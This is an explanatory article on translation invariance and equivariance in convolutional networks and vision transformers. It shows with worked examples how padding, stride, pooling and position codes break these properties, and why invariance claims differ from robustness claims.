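# Invariance and Equivariance in Deep Vision Models, and What They Imply for Robustness Claims

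## What invariance and equivariance mean

Invariance and equivariance describe how a computer vision model's output responds when its input image undergoes a known transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. An invariant model's output stays the same, while an equivariant model's output changes in a matching, predictable way. In machine learning, the terms are mostly used about convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the image models behind much of the progress in computer vision during the 2010s, often in claims such as "this network is translation-invariant, so it is robust to small camera movements."

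Invariance means that a function's output stays the same when the image is shifted. Robustness to camera movement means that the model's answers stay correct when the camera moves, and it needs separate evidence. A network can be exactly invariant to the shifts covered by a theorem and still fail when a real camera turns. Conversely, the shifts that occur in practice may cause little trouble for a network with no built-in invariance.

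### The definitions

An image is represented as a grid of numbers, one for each position and colour channel. A convolutional layer slides a small table of weights, the kernel, over this grid. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, a feature map, whose high values mark where the image resembles the kernel's pattern. The layer uses the same weights at every position, and most of what follows depends on this. The last part of a classifier, the head, turns the final feature maps into one score per class, and the highest score gives the label.

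Write x for an image, g for a transformation, gx for the transformed image and f for the model or some part of it. Then f is invariant to g if, for every x,

f(gx) = f(x),

and equivariant if

f(gx) = g′f(x),

where g′ is a transformation of the output that depends on g alone. The last condition matters, because if g′ could vary with the image, almost any change in the output would count as equivariance. But g′ need not be the same operation as g. If a layer's output grid is half as fine as its input grid, a shift of two pixels going in should appear as a shift of one coming out. And if g′ does nothing, the second formula turns into the first, so invariance is a special case of equivariance.

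Whether invariance or equivariance is desirable depends on the task. A classifier of whole photographs should be invariant to small shifts, while a detector that draws boxes around objects should move its boxes along with them. *Equivariant neural networks*, an online introduction to the subject, gives two examples from chemistry: a molecule's energy does not depend on its orientation, but the forces on its atoms rotate with the molecule.

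A row of six pixels is enough to show both properties. In this example, the kernel doubles each pixel's value and adds the value of its right-hand neighbour. The row wraps around, so the last pixel's right-hand neighbour is the first pixel.

| | Input | After convolution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 2 1 0 0 0 | 2 5 2 0 0 0 | 9 |
| Shifted one place right | 0 0 2 1 0 0 | 0 2 5 2 0 0 | 9 |

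The convolution output has moved one place, just as the input did, and its sum has not changed. Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove the general version in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* If the response moves exactly as the image moves, the two responses contain the same numbers in different places, so their sums agree. The sums still agree after a nonlinear step, as long as it is applied to each value separately. For example, subtracting 3 from every value and replacing negative results with zero turns the two outputs into 0 2 0 0 0 0 and 0 0 2 0 0 0, each with sum 2.

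The convolution is needed because the sum of the raw pixels, though already invariant, can be the same for different patterns. The row 1 0 1 0 1 0 has a different pattern from the original row, but both sum to 3. After the convolution, the subtraction and the cut-off at zero, the new row gives 0 and the original gives 2. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026) makes the same point about vision in general: if the first stage averages away all spatial information, distinct objects can become indistinguishable. This is why networks usually keep features equivariant through most of their layers and summarize them late.

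### The stacking rule

Suppose that a feature extractor f is equivariant, and that a head h is invariant to the transformation g′ that comes out of it. Then

h(f(gx)) = h(g′f(x)) = h(f(x)).

The first step uses the equivariance of f and the second uses the invariance of h, so the model is invariant. *Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) gives this argument for shifts, with a head that first averages each feature map over all positions. If the extractor is a chain of layers, each layer has to be equivariant, and the next layer has to be equivariant to the transformation that appears in its output.

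The rule also applies to architectures other than CNNs. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, with extra numbers that encode each patch's position. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) applies the rule to them by making the patch step, the position encoding and the attention layers each equivariant, then adding an invariant pooling head.

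A single layer that isn't equivariant removes the guarantee. In the six-pixel example, a layer with a stride of 2 would keep only the first, third and fifth values after the convolution, and the two sums would become 4 and 5. Most CNNs contain several such layers.

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues prove in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* that a model can be invariant even when neither its feature extractor nor its classifier is. In a contrived example, one layer multiplies each value by its position number, and the next divides by the same number before summing. Neither layer respects shifts on its own, but together they compute a plain sum. Inspecting the layers one at a time can therefore establish invariance but cannot refute it. Refuting it requires a transformed image on which the output changes.

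### What a complete claim specifies

Kvinge and colleagues begin by objecting that people often call a model "invariant" even though the word's meaning depends strongly on context. To make the meaning precise, one has to specify the output, the transformations and the inputs, and say whether the property holds exactly.

For a classifier, the output might be the label, the scores or the features passed to the classification head. Invariant features imply invariant scores, and invariant scores imply an invariant label, but the reverse implications do not hold. For example, a shift can halve the top class's score without changing the label. This may be harmless if an application uses only the label. But label invariance is not enough if the application treats the score as a measure of confidence, or if an engineer reuses the features for a new task.

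The transformations need the most care because "translation" covers at least three operations. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. No information is lost, which is why nearly all the exact theorems are about cyclic shifts. Experimenters also like them because, as *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (2019) notes, circular convolutions avoid border problems, so any loss of equivariance comes from the feature extractor itself. But a cyclic shift of an ordinary photograph is unrealistic because it attaches a strip of the left edge to the right edge. Michaeli and colleagues do list cases in which the operation is natural, including an object on a uniform background, as in a retinal scan, and the horizontal rotation of a 360-degree panorama.

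A crop shift moves the crop window over a larger image. In the experiments of Michaeli and colleagues, the window is 224 by 224 pixels and the image is 256 by 256. Old content leaves on one side and new content enters on the other, as when a camera turns slightly. No architecture can guarantee exact invariance to this, because the object may leave the frame. In the six-pixel row, for example, shifting the contents two places to the left and filling the right with zeros pushes the 2 out of view, and the sum after convolution falls from 9 to 3. A crop shift is also not a function of the cropped image, since the entering pixels come from outside it, so the formula f(gx) = f(x) makes sense only if x stands for the larger image.

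A fractional shift moves the image by part of a pixel and fills in the new values by interpolation. Michaeli and colleagues point out that a camera in continuous motion rarely displaces its image by a whole number of pixels, so fractional shifts are the common case outside the laboratory. A network that handles whole-pixel shifts perfectly can still fail on fractional ones. Shifting the original row by half a pixel, by averaging neighbours, gives 0 1 1.5 0.5 0 0. After the convolution, the subtraction of 3 and the cut-off at zero, the sum is 1, whereas every whole-pixel cyclic shift of the same row gives 2.

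These differences affect measured results, and a ranking of models under one kind of shift may not hold under another. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) reports 100% consistency, up to numerical error, for cyclic shifts and tabulates ordinary shifts separately. Consistency here is the share of images whose predicted label stays the same after the shift. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a plain vision transformer degraded more than the other added baselines under crop shifts, but under fractional shifts it did better than three designs that mix transformer and convolutional ideas. Equivariance to rotation or rescaling is a separate property that ordinary convolutions lack, so a claim about translation does not cover it.

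An exact invariance guarantee for a realistic CNN usually covers only a restricted set of shifts. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (2021) states that a CNN with circular padding and global pooling is invariant to cyclic shifts by any multiple of the product of its strides. For a network with five layers of stride 2, these are multiples of 32 pixels. For shifts in between, the network is at best approximately invariant, and the degree of invariance has to be measured, for example by consistency or the average distance between outputs.

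*Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) gives a fully specified invariance claim. The output is one of two labels, the transformations are circular translations by whole pixels, the inputs are all possible inputs, and the equality is exact. Such a claim can be proved, but its conditions are far from those of real camera images.

### Full and partial invariance

Azulay and Weiss draw their most useful distinction about the remaining item, the inputs. A fully translation-invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its translated version. Their example is a classifier that uses only an image's power spectrum, which is the strength of each spatial frequency in the image. A cyclic shift moves the peaks of the waves that make up an image but doesn't change their strengths, so the classifier's output stays the same for every image.

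A partially invariant system gives the same output for transformed copies of a pattern only if the pattern appeared in the training set or resembles one that did. One example is a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, trained on many shifted copies of each image. It treats shifted copies of its training images alike, but may give different outputs for shifted copies of an image unlike any it was trained on.

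Partial invariance can still be useful. Kvinge and colleagues remark that a user may care only about the data the model will actually meet, and if those data look like the training set, a partially invariant model may serve perfectly well. However, its invariance cannot be assumed to hold on other data. A test on standard benchmark photographs cannot distinguish partially invariant models from fully invariant ones, because both pass it. They differ on unusual images, which a robustness claim is usually supposed to cover.

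### Where the common belief came from

The idea that a visual system should ignore position predates deep learning; *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* traces it to a 1947 paper by Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch. The claim about convolutional-type networks goes back to *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), which described a direct forerunner of today's CNNs. The neocognitron alternates two kinds of cells, called S-cells and C-cells. S-cells detect features. All the S-cells in one plane have the same input weights at different positions, so when a pattern moves, a different S-cell in the same plane responds. This property is equivariance, though Fukushima does not use the word. A C-cell responds whenever at least one S-cell in its neighbourhood responds strongly, so it stays active when the pattern moves slightly. In the last layer, each plane has a single C-cell that covers the whole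 input.

Fukushima simulated the neocognitron on a grid of 16 by 16 cells with five patterns, the digits 0 to 4, and presented each one 20 times at random positions. Afterwards each digit activated one C-cell of its own in the last layer. Fukushima wrote in the abstract that the response of these cells "is not affected by the pattern's position at all," but more cautiously in the introduction that it is "little affected." The simulation is good evidence about five digits and some distorted versions of them, but it could not establish full invariance. The network's grids also shrink from 16 by 16 to 2 by 2 before the last layer, and this kind of step was later found to cause problems for invariance.

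Later writers kept the stronger wording. Biscione and Bowers (2021), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, collect examples, including a 2018 passage by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus wrote that convolution makes networks "innately capture" translational invariance, so that a circle in the top left can be presumed to be the same as a circle in the bottom right. This is correct as a description of the kernel, because the same detector fires in both cases. But it fires at different places on the feature map, so the output of the convolution changes. Biscione and Bowers think such claims confuse equivariance with invariance, which was their whole explanation in an earlier, shorter paper, *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020).

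The 2021 paper identifies a second confusion, between two abilities that can both be described as invariance. A network has "trained" invariance if it has seen a class at many positions and recognises new members of the class at those positions. It has "online" invariance if it can learn an object at one position and immediately recognise it at others, as people do. High accuracy on shifted test images may reflect only trained invariance, though the paper's experiments show that suitable training can also produce online invariance.

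Some of the confusion comes from older terminology. Engineers who study linear systems have long called a system "translation-invariant" if it behaves the same everywhere. *Applying the convolution theorem to the two-dimensional magnetic inverse problem* (2026), a physics paper, explains clearly that the kernel is invariant under a shift of coordinates, while the relation between input and output is equivariant. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) carefully distinguishes the two properties and warns that standard pooling does not guarantee invariance, but it mistakenly describes subsampling as inherently equivariant, when it is not equivariant for most shifts.

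### Two senses of robustness

The second half of the running claim has an ambiguity of its own. Let y be the correct label of x, and let f give the model's label. Robustness to transformations means that

f(gx) = y for every g in a stated set,

for example all shifts of up to three pixels. The share of images for which this holds is the worst-case accuracy. Robustness to norm-bounded perturbations means that

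f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where δ is a change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ measures its size and ε is the limit. A common measure is the largest change to any single pixel. Much of the research on adversarial examples, which are images altered on purpose to cause errors, uses this second definition.

Unlike both definitions, invariance does not require correct answers. A classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly invariant. Kvinge and colleagues found that networks with random weights can be more invariant than networks that have learned invariance or have it built in. Exact invariance to a set of shifts implies only that the worst-case accuracy over those shifts equals the ordinary accuracy, which may be low.

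The two sets of changes also barely overlap. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some pixels by the full range from black to white, whereas adversarial research on small photographs typically limits each pixel's change to 8/255 of that range. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) tested this on the whole test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. After mild scaling, rotation and translation, no image stayed within the usual limits under any of three measures of the size of a change, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Conversely, faint independent noise on every pixel is well within the limits but does not correspond to any movement in the image.

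Attack methods do not transfer cleanly either. For norm-bounded perturbations, an attacker can usually follow the model's gradient to a damaging change. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that this search does not reliably locate the worst rotation or translation, and they called spatial robustness a "fundamentally different setting." *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves that, for a simple two-class problem, robustness to norm-bounded perturbations and robustness to spatial transformations are nearly mutually exclusive. A model can withstand pixel noise by relying on one strong feature at a known position, but a translation of up to three pixels each way can move that feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the other features. The proof does not establish how far this conflict extends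 to real networks, but it rules out any general inference from one kind of robustness to the other.

Camera movement doesn't fit either definition well. A camera that tilts or moves sideways changes the perspective of the scene as well as its position in the frame, so even a proof of invariance to every translation doesn't guarantee robustness to that change. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) argues that a norm bound treats pixels as independent when real disturbances change them together. Its alternative certifies mixtures of example images, but the paper acknowledges that this leaves out changes of viewpoint. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) models camera movement directly. It uses homographies, the projective maps that relate two views of a flat surface, to compute how each pixel value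 depends on the camera's position and angle. It then bounds those values so that a verifier can check the network's answer over a range of movements. The method revealed systematic weaknesses on a standard verification benchmark and practical vulnerabilities in a case study of an airport runway classifier.

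## Which layers break equivariance

By the stacking rule, a model is invariant to a shift if every layer before the head carries the shift through to its output and the head's output does not depend on the shift. Inspecting a network therefore means going through its layers in order and working out which shifts each one preserves.

### Convolution and padding

A convolution with stride 1 is equivariant to every whole-pixel shift, as long as the image has no edges. So is any operation that treats each value separately, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. *Translation Insensitive CNNs* (Sundaramoorthi and Wang, 2019) uses the stacking rule to prove that a stack of such layers followed by an average over all positions is translation-invariant, whatever its learned weights.

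The proof assumes an infinite grid, but real feature maps have edges. A kernel three pixels wide needs a neighbour on each side, and the first pixel in a row has none on its left. Most networks supply the missing values by zero padding, which puts a border of zeros around each feature map. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) shows that this border lets a convolution encode absolute position.

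Zero padding can break translation equivariance, as a row of six pixels shows. A kernel that copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, with a zero beyond the last pixel, turns 0 0 0 0 0 1 into 0 0 0 0 1 0. But it turns 1 0 0 0 0 0 into six zeros, because the copied 1 would land one place to the left of the grid. The maximum over all positions is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the output still depends on whether the bright pixel was at the left edge, even after global pooling. Three such layers erase a 1 anywhere in the first three places, and each further layer adds one more place.

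Kayhan and van Gemert measured how far inwards the effect reaches in real architectures. They put small photographs in the top-left or bottom-right corner of a black square, added a black border around the square, and tested whether networks could tell the two corners apart. ResNet-18 still could with a 128-pixel border. No pixel in a 224-pixel input is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so such a network can detect absolute position anywhere in the image.

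They then tested whether a network uses position when the task does not call for it. Each image is a black square of 32 by 32 pixels with one red and one green block. The red block is to the left of the green one in class 1 and to the right in class 2. Height is irrelevant to this rule, but in the 2,000 training images class 1 always appears near the top and class 2 near the bottom. One test set keeps this arrangement and the other swaps it. The network has four convolutional layers followed by global max pooling, and the accuracies are averages over ten training runs.

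| Border handling | Heights as in training | Heights swapped |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, output larger than the input | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 8.4% means the zero-padded network had mostly learned to classify by height. Removing the padding makes the problem worse, because pixels near the edge then enter fewer of the kernel's sums than pixels in the middle. The last row uses enough zeros that every kernel weight is applied to every pixel, so no response is lost at the edge. Circular padding also removes the dependence on height, but it places content from one edge next to the opposite edge, which Kayhan and van Gemert blame for its lower accuracy.

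In this experiment, height predicted the class perfectly during training, so the results show what a network can do with padding but are a poor guide to how much ordinary networks depend on it. Kayhan and van Gemert also trained networks on 200 classes from ImageNet, the standard large collection of labelled photographs. With the wider padding, consistency under diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels rose from 86.4% to 88.4% for ResNet-18 and from 90.8% to 91.7% for the much deeper ResNet-101. Padding therefore explains some of the inconsistency on photographs, but most of it remains after this change.

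An average can hide a serious failure in one part of the image. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) investigated a traffic-light detector that found a light in one frame of a road scene but missed it in the next, after the car had moved forward and the image had shifted slightly up or down. They fed the network an all-zero image, for which every feature map would be constant if the borders had no influence. Instead, lines appeared along the borders and spread inwards in deeper layers. One band near the top of the image raised the "background" score and lowered the "traffic light" score. A clearly visible light inside this band received a detection score of 7%, and moving the scene up or down restored a high score. When they replaced the zero padding with a mirrored copy of the border pixels, the detector found lights in the former blind spot too, which is good evidence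 that the padding had caused it.

Padding can also be uneven. A layer with a 3-pixel kernel, stride 2 and one zero on each side of a 224-pixel row centres its kernel on pixels 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 223. At the first position the kernel covers the zero on the left, but at the last it covers pixels 222 to 224 and misses the zero on the right. With a 225-pixel row, the last centre is pixel 225, so the kernel covers the right-hand zero too. Alsallakh and colleagues found that at the usual input size of 224 this imbalance occurs at all five subsampling layers in ResNet and MobileNet classifiers, and that it leaves the trained kernels visibly asymmetric. Retraining at 225 pixels, with no extra image content, reduced the asymmetry and raised the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points.

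Despite this, zero padding is still the norm. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that between 1% and 3% of a network's complexity is devoted to the edge of the data. It also explains that designers accept zero padding because models with fixed padding score better when the training and test data come from the same source. Benchmark scores will therefore not reveal the problem.

### Stride

Stride affects equivariance across the whole image, while the damage from padding starts at the edges. *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Mouton, Myburgh and Davel, 2021) gives a small example with a kernel that adds the two pixels on either side of a position. The table shows the kernel's output for three versions of a row, first in full and then with a stride of 2.

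| Input | All outputs | Every second output | Sum of every second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 1 2 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 0 | 0 1 1 0 | 2 |
| Shifted by one | 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 0 | 0 0 2 2 | 4 |
| Shifted by two | 0 0 0 0 1 2 1 2 | 0 0 1 1 | 2 |

The full output shifts with the input. With a stride of 2, shifting the input by one place changes the output values and doubles their sum. Shifting it by two places moves the original output values by one place.

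This is why a network with five layers of stride 2 is guaranteed to be equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels, its total stride. A shift of 32 pixels becomes a shift of 16 after the first layer, then 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. A shift of 16 pixels is already down to 1 after the fourth layer, and the fifth would have to reduce it to half a step, which the grid cannot represent. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* calls this periodic equivariance and notes that each layer of stride 2 doubles the period.

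With a total stride of 32, the architecture guarantees equivariance only for shifts that are multiples of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or 1 in 1,024 (32 × 32) whole-pixel shifts. For InceptionResNetV2, a deeper network whose subsampling factor Azulay and Weiss put at 60, the share is 1 in 3,600. Azulay and Weiss point out that Simoncelli and colleagues had warned in the signal-processing literature in 1992 that a system of convolution and subsampling cannot be literally translation-invariant.

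Even 1 in 1,024 overstates how well the guarantee supports the claim about small camera movements. The smallest nonzero shift with a guarantee is 32 pixels, a seventh of the width of a 224-pixel image, so the guarantee covers no movement that one would call small. The network may still give the same answer after a small movement, but that would be because of its learned weights or the particular image.

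### Max pooling

Max pooling divides a feature map into small windows and keeps the largest value in each. Whether a small shift changes the output depends on where the feature sits in its window, so max pooling provides only some of the invariance that many introductions to CNNs credit it with. With a window size and stride of 2, the row 0 0 5 0 0 0 becomes 0 5 0. Shifting the row one place to the right gives 0 0 0 5 0 0, which also becomes 0 5 0, because the 5 is still in the second window. But shifting the original row one place to the left moves the 5 into the first window, and the output changes to 5 0 0.

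With a wider feature, the output can change in content as well as in position. In an example from *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, max pooling turns the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. After a cyclic shift by one place, every window contains a 1, and the output is 1 1 1 1. The sum has gone from 2 to 4, so global pooling afterwards cannot remove the difference. The paper explains this by splitting max pooling into two steps. The first takes the maximum around every position, with stride 1, and is equivariant. The second keeps every other result, which is ordinary subsampling and breaks equivariance.

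Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps*, worked out when the first max-pooling layer of a CNN is nearly shift-invariant. Networks trained on photographs tend to learn first-layer kernels that look like short stretches of a wave with a definite direction and wavelength. As an edge or texture moves under such a kernel, the response oscillates, while the height of its crests changes only slowly. If the pooling window contains samples from enough different points in the wave's cycle, one of them will be near a crest, so the maximum follows the crest height and a small shift hardly alters it. If the samples all fall at the same point in the cycle, they are nearly equal, and the maximum rises and falls as the image moves.

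Whether the pooled output stays close to the crest height depends on the kernel's wavelength and direction. Leterme and colleagues tested the theory with a fixed set of wave-like filters and found that the output was nearly shift-invariant only where it stayed close to that height. The same pooling layer can therefore be stable in some channels and unstable in others. Their result applies to early layers, where kernels have this wave-like form, and may not hold for later pooling layers.

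Stride combined with pooling can even help when a later layer is sensitive to position, because it makes shifts smaller. A shift of four pixels at the input becomes a shift of one step after two layers of stride 2. Mouton and colleagues trained three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and compared the output scores before and after random shifts of up to 10 pixels, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the two sets of scores are proportional. With 5 by 5 pooling windows, raising the total stride from 1 to 8 increased the similarity from 0.62 to 0.79. With 2 by 2 windows, the similarity fell from 0.63 to 0.61. They conclude that stride helps only if neighbouring values are so similar that it matters little which ones the layer keeps.

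### What subsampling needs

The sampling theorem from signal processing makes "similar enough" precise. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves of different lengths. Regularly spaced samples determine the whole signal if its shortest wave has more than two samples per cycle. At a stride of 2, every wave must therefore have a cycle longer than four pixels. The pattern 0 1 0 1 0 1 has a cycle of two pixels, and keeping every second value gives either 0 0 0 or 1 1 1, depending on the starting position. Sampling has turned fine stripes into a flat area whose brightness depends on their position, which is a simple case of aliasing.

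Azulay and Weiss turn the theorem into a condition on feature maps. Write r(x) for the response at position x on the full grid, and xᵢ for the positions that remain after subsampling. The feature map is *shiftable* if a fixed interpolation rule recovers every response on the full grid from the remaining ones:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

Here B is a fixed function that spreads each sample over its surroundings. The sampling theorem guarantees that such a function exists if the feature map contains no wavelengths too short for the stride.

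Shiftability is enough to make global pooling invariant again, and the proof takes one line. Add up both sides over all positions x on the full grid:

Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The inner sum, K, is the total of B's values. It is the same for every sample because, edges aside, moving B along the grid does not change its total. So the sum over the samples is always the full sum divided by K. A shift of the image leaves the full sum unchanged, as before, and therefore the sum over the samples as well. The individual samples do change. In a shiftable feature map those changes cancel in the sum. (Readers who move between papers should know that Mouton and colleagues use the word "shiftable" differently, for shifts that are multiples of the stride.)

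Whether a feature map meets the condition depends on how sharply its values rise and fall. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a unit that responds to an object part only when the part is exactly in the centre of its receptive field. With a stride of 2, the unit responds when the part is on an even pixel but not when it is on an odd one, so the sum jumps between two values. A unit with a broader response is active in both cases, and its sum can stay constant.

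### How a nonlinearity undoes the blur

The theorem suggests blurring a feature map before subsampling it, to remove the short waves. This would be enough in a purely linear system, but a CNN also contains nonlinear steps, and Azulay and Weiss show with a small example why these break the guarantee. They take a single spike and a copy shifted one place to the left, blur both with the weights 1 4 6 4 1, and keep every second value.

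| Step | Spike | Sum | Shifted spike | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| ReLU with a bias of −5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

The sums after sampling agree because one version keeps the blur weights 4 and 4 and the other keeps 1, 6 and 1, and both sets add up to 8. Subtracting 5 from each value and applying an ordinary ReLU, which sets negative results to 0, changes the sums to 0 and 1. The last row in the original paper gives 0 and 6, which results from keeping every value above 5 unchanged, but the sums differ either way.

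Swapping the last two steps shows what went wrong. A ReLU treats each value separately, so applying it before the sampling gives the same final result. On the full grid, subtracting 5 from the blurred spike 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 and setting negative values to zero leaves 0 0 0 1 0 0 0. This removes the blur, so the layer is in effect sampling an unblurred spike, which it hits or misses depending on the spike's position.

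A stronger blur does not solve the problem. The 1 4 6 4 1 blur reduces short waves without removing them all, but Azulay and Weiss repeat the calculation with the ideal filter, which removes every wave that is too short. After sampling, one version is a single 1 surrounded by zeros. In the other, the two largest values are about 0.64 each, and the rest, some of them negative, bring the total to exactly 1. A ReLU with any threshold between 0.64 and 1 leaves a positive value in the first version and only zeros in the second. The half-pixel example in the previous section has the same cause, since the cut-off at zero changed the sum from 2 to 1 without any subsampling.

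Blurring before every stride, the best-known repair for aliasing, therefore cannot guarantee invariance in a network with ReLUs between its strides. Whether the sums are preserved depends on the learned weights and biases. Azulay and Weiss identify one arrangement that does guarantee invariance, in which every layer except the last has stride 1 and a suitable blur comes just before the last layer. Nearly the whole network must then run at full resolution, which takes a lot of computation for large images.

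Sundaramoorthi and Wang prove a weaker property, which they call translation insensitivity, for subsampled networks with smooth kernels. It requires that a shift by s change the output by at most C|s| for some constant C. On a pixel grid, however, the smallest shift is one pixel, so any output with a limited range satisfies the definition if C is large enough. The bound is informative only when C is small, and in their single-layer result C grows with the number of pixels. The result therefore supports little beyond the intuition that smooth kernels make a network less sensitive to shifts.

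### Vision transformers: patches and position codes

A vision transformer splits an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels. Its first layer multiplies the pixels of each patch by the same table of weights to produce a list of numbers called a token. *Alias-Free ViT* points out that this is the same computation as a convolution whose kernel and stride both equal the patch size. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* proves that the token grid moves intact if the image shifts by a multiple of the patch size. For 16-pixel patches, that is 1 in 256 whole-pixel shifts. After any other shift, the patch boundaries divide the image in different places, so each patch contains different content.

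The share is larger than the 1 in 1,024 of a typical CNN, but position codes usually remove even that. In an attention layer, each token's new value is a weighted average over all the tokens, with weights based on how the tokens' contents compare. Reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs, so without further information the layer would treat an image and a shuffled version of it alike. Designers therefore add a position code. In the original design the code is absolute, meaning that the network learns one list of numbers for each place in the grid and adds it to whichever token is there.

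A transformer with absolute position codes represents the patch at position i by the token E(xᵢ) + eᵢ, where E(xᵢ) is the patch's embedding and eᵢ is the code for that position. If the image shifts right by exactly one patch, the same content produces the token E(xᵢ) + eᵢ₊₁ at the next position. The new token is not a shifted copy of the old one, because the position code does not move with the content. The architecture therefore does not guarantee equivariance for any non-zero shift.

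Relative codes depend only on the offset between two tokens, so a shift by whole tokens leaves them unchanged unless one token wraps around the edge of the grid and the other doesn't. When a grid with 14 columns shifts cyclically by one column, for example, a token in the last column re-enters in the first, while its left-hand neighbour moves into the last. Their offset changes from 1 to −13, and the code changes with it. A relative code is exactly equivariant to cyclic shifts only if it measures offsets around the wrap, so that −13 counts as 1. This edge effect accounts for an apparent disagreement between two papers. *Alias-Free ViT* states that relative codes preserve equivariance to shifts by whole tokens, while *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* counts the relative codes of Swin, a popular transformer design, among the parts that break it.

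Swin-type designs restrict attention to windows of neighbouring tokens, which introduces another period. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* notes that a shift that is not a multiple of the window size changes which tokens share a window. For example, with patches 4 pixels wide and windows 7 tokens wide, only shifts by multiples of 28 pixels keep the same groupings.

The two papers on shift equivariance also differ about layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each token's values and divides by their standard deviation. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* lists it as equivariant, which is correct for shifts by whole tokens, because each token undergoes the same calculation in its new place. *Alias-Free ViT* lists it as breaking equivariance, which is correct for fractional shifts, because these create values between the original tokens. Suppose two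 neighbouring tokens are (3, −3) and (−1, 1). Normalising them gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the token halfway between these is (0, 0). But the token halfway between the originals is (1, −1), which normalising leaves unchanged. Shifting before normalising therefore gives a different result from shifting afterwards. The nonlinear steps between attention layers cause the same problem as ReLU does in a CNN. The class token, an extra token that many transformers use to collect information for the head, has no position in the grid.

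Rotation adds an obstacle inside the patches. *Eq.Bot* (2026), a paper about robot control, considers rotations that map the patch grid onto itself, such as a quarter turn, and shows that they both move each patch to a new place and rearrange the pixels within it. A translation by whole patches only moves the patches. After a rotation, the tokens would transform predictably only if the embedding weights responded to the rearranged pixels by a fixed rule and the position codes obeyed the same rule. The standard architecture doesn't enforce either condition.

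### Removing position codes from DINOv2

*What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much position codes matter in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, whose features are used in practice as a starting point for many other tasks. The aim was to segment microscope images of materials by assigning every pixel to a type of material. Such images look much the same everywhere and have no preferred direction, so features that vary with position are a nuisance.

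They first measured how much information about position the features contain. For each of 100 microscope images, they fitted a linear formula that predicts a patch's coordinates from its features. They fitted it on about 2.5% of the patches and tested it on the rest. The score, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a formula no better than always guessing the average. DINOv2's small version scored 0.86. It scored 0.89 on images of pure noise, which have no content that could reveal a patch's position.

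Its successor DINOv3 scored even higher, at 0.97, although it uses a relative code. This rotary code rotates the numbers that two tokens compare by an amount that depends on the tokens' positions, so only the offset between them affects the comparison. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found the same bias in DINOv3 with a different method, matching parts of one image to parts of another. Features from the left side of the first image tended to match the left side of the second, whatever the images showed. Like Pawlowsky and colleagues, they found the effect weaker in DINOv2.

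A relative code can therefore leave absolute position in the features. One way is through the edges again, since a token in the left-hand column has neighbours only on its right, and a code that distinguishes left from right makes that detectable. To test which codes allow it, Pawlowsky and colleagues trained a single attention layer to output each token's coordinates from a fixed random input. The layer succeeded with both absolute and rotary codes. But models with these codes do not always develop strong positional features. EVA02, which also uses rotary codes, scored only 0.09 on the microscope images, and three models with absolute codes, trained with labels or captions, scored between 0.07 and 0.21. The training method evidently matters too, though Pawlowsky and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why.

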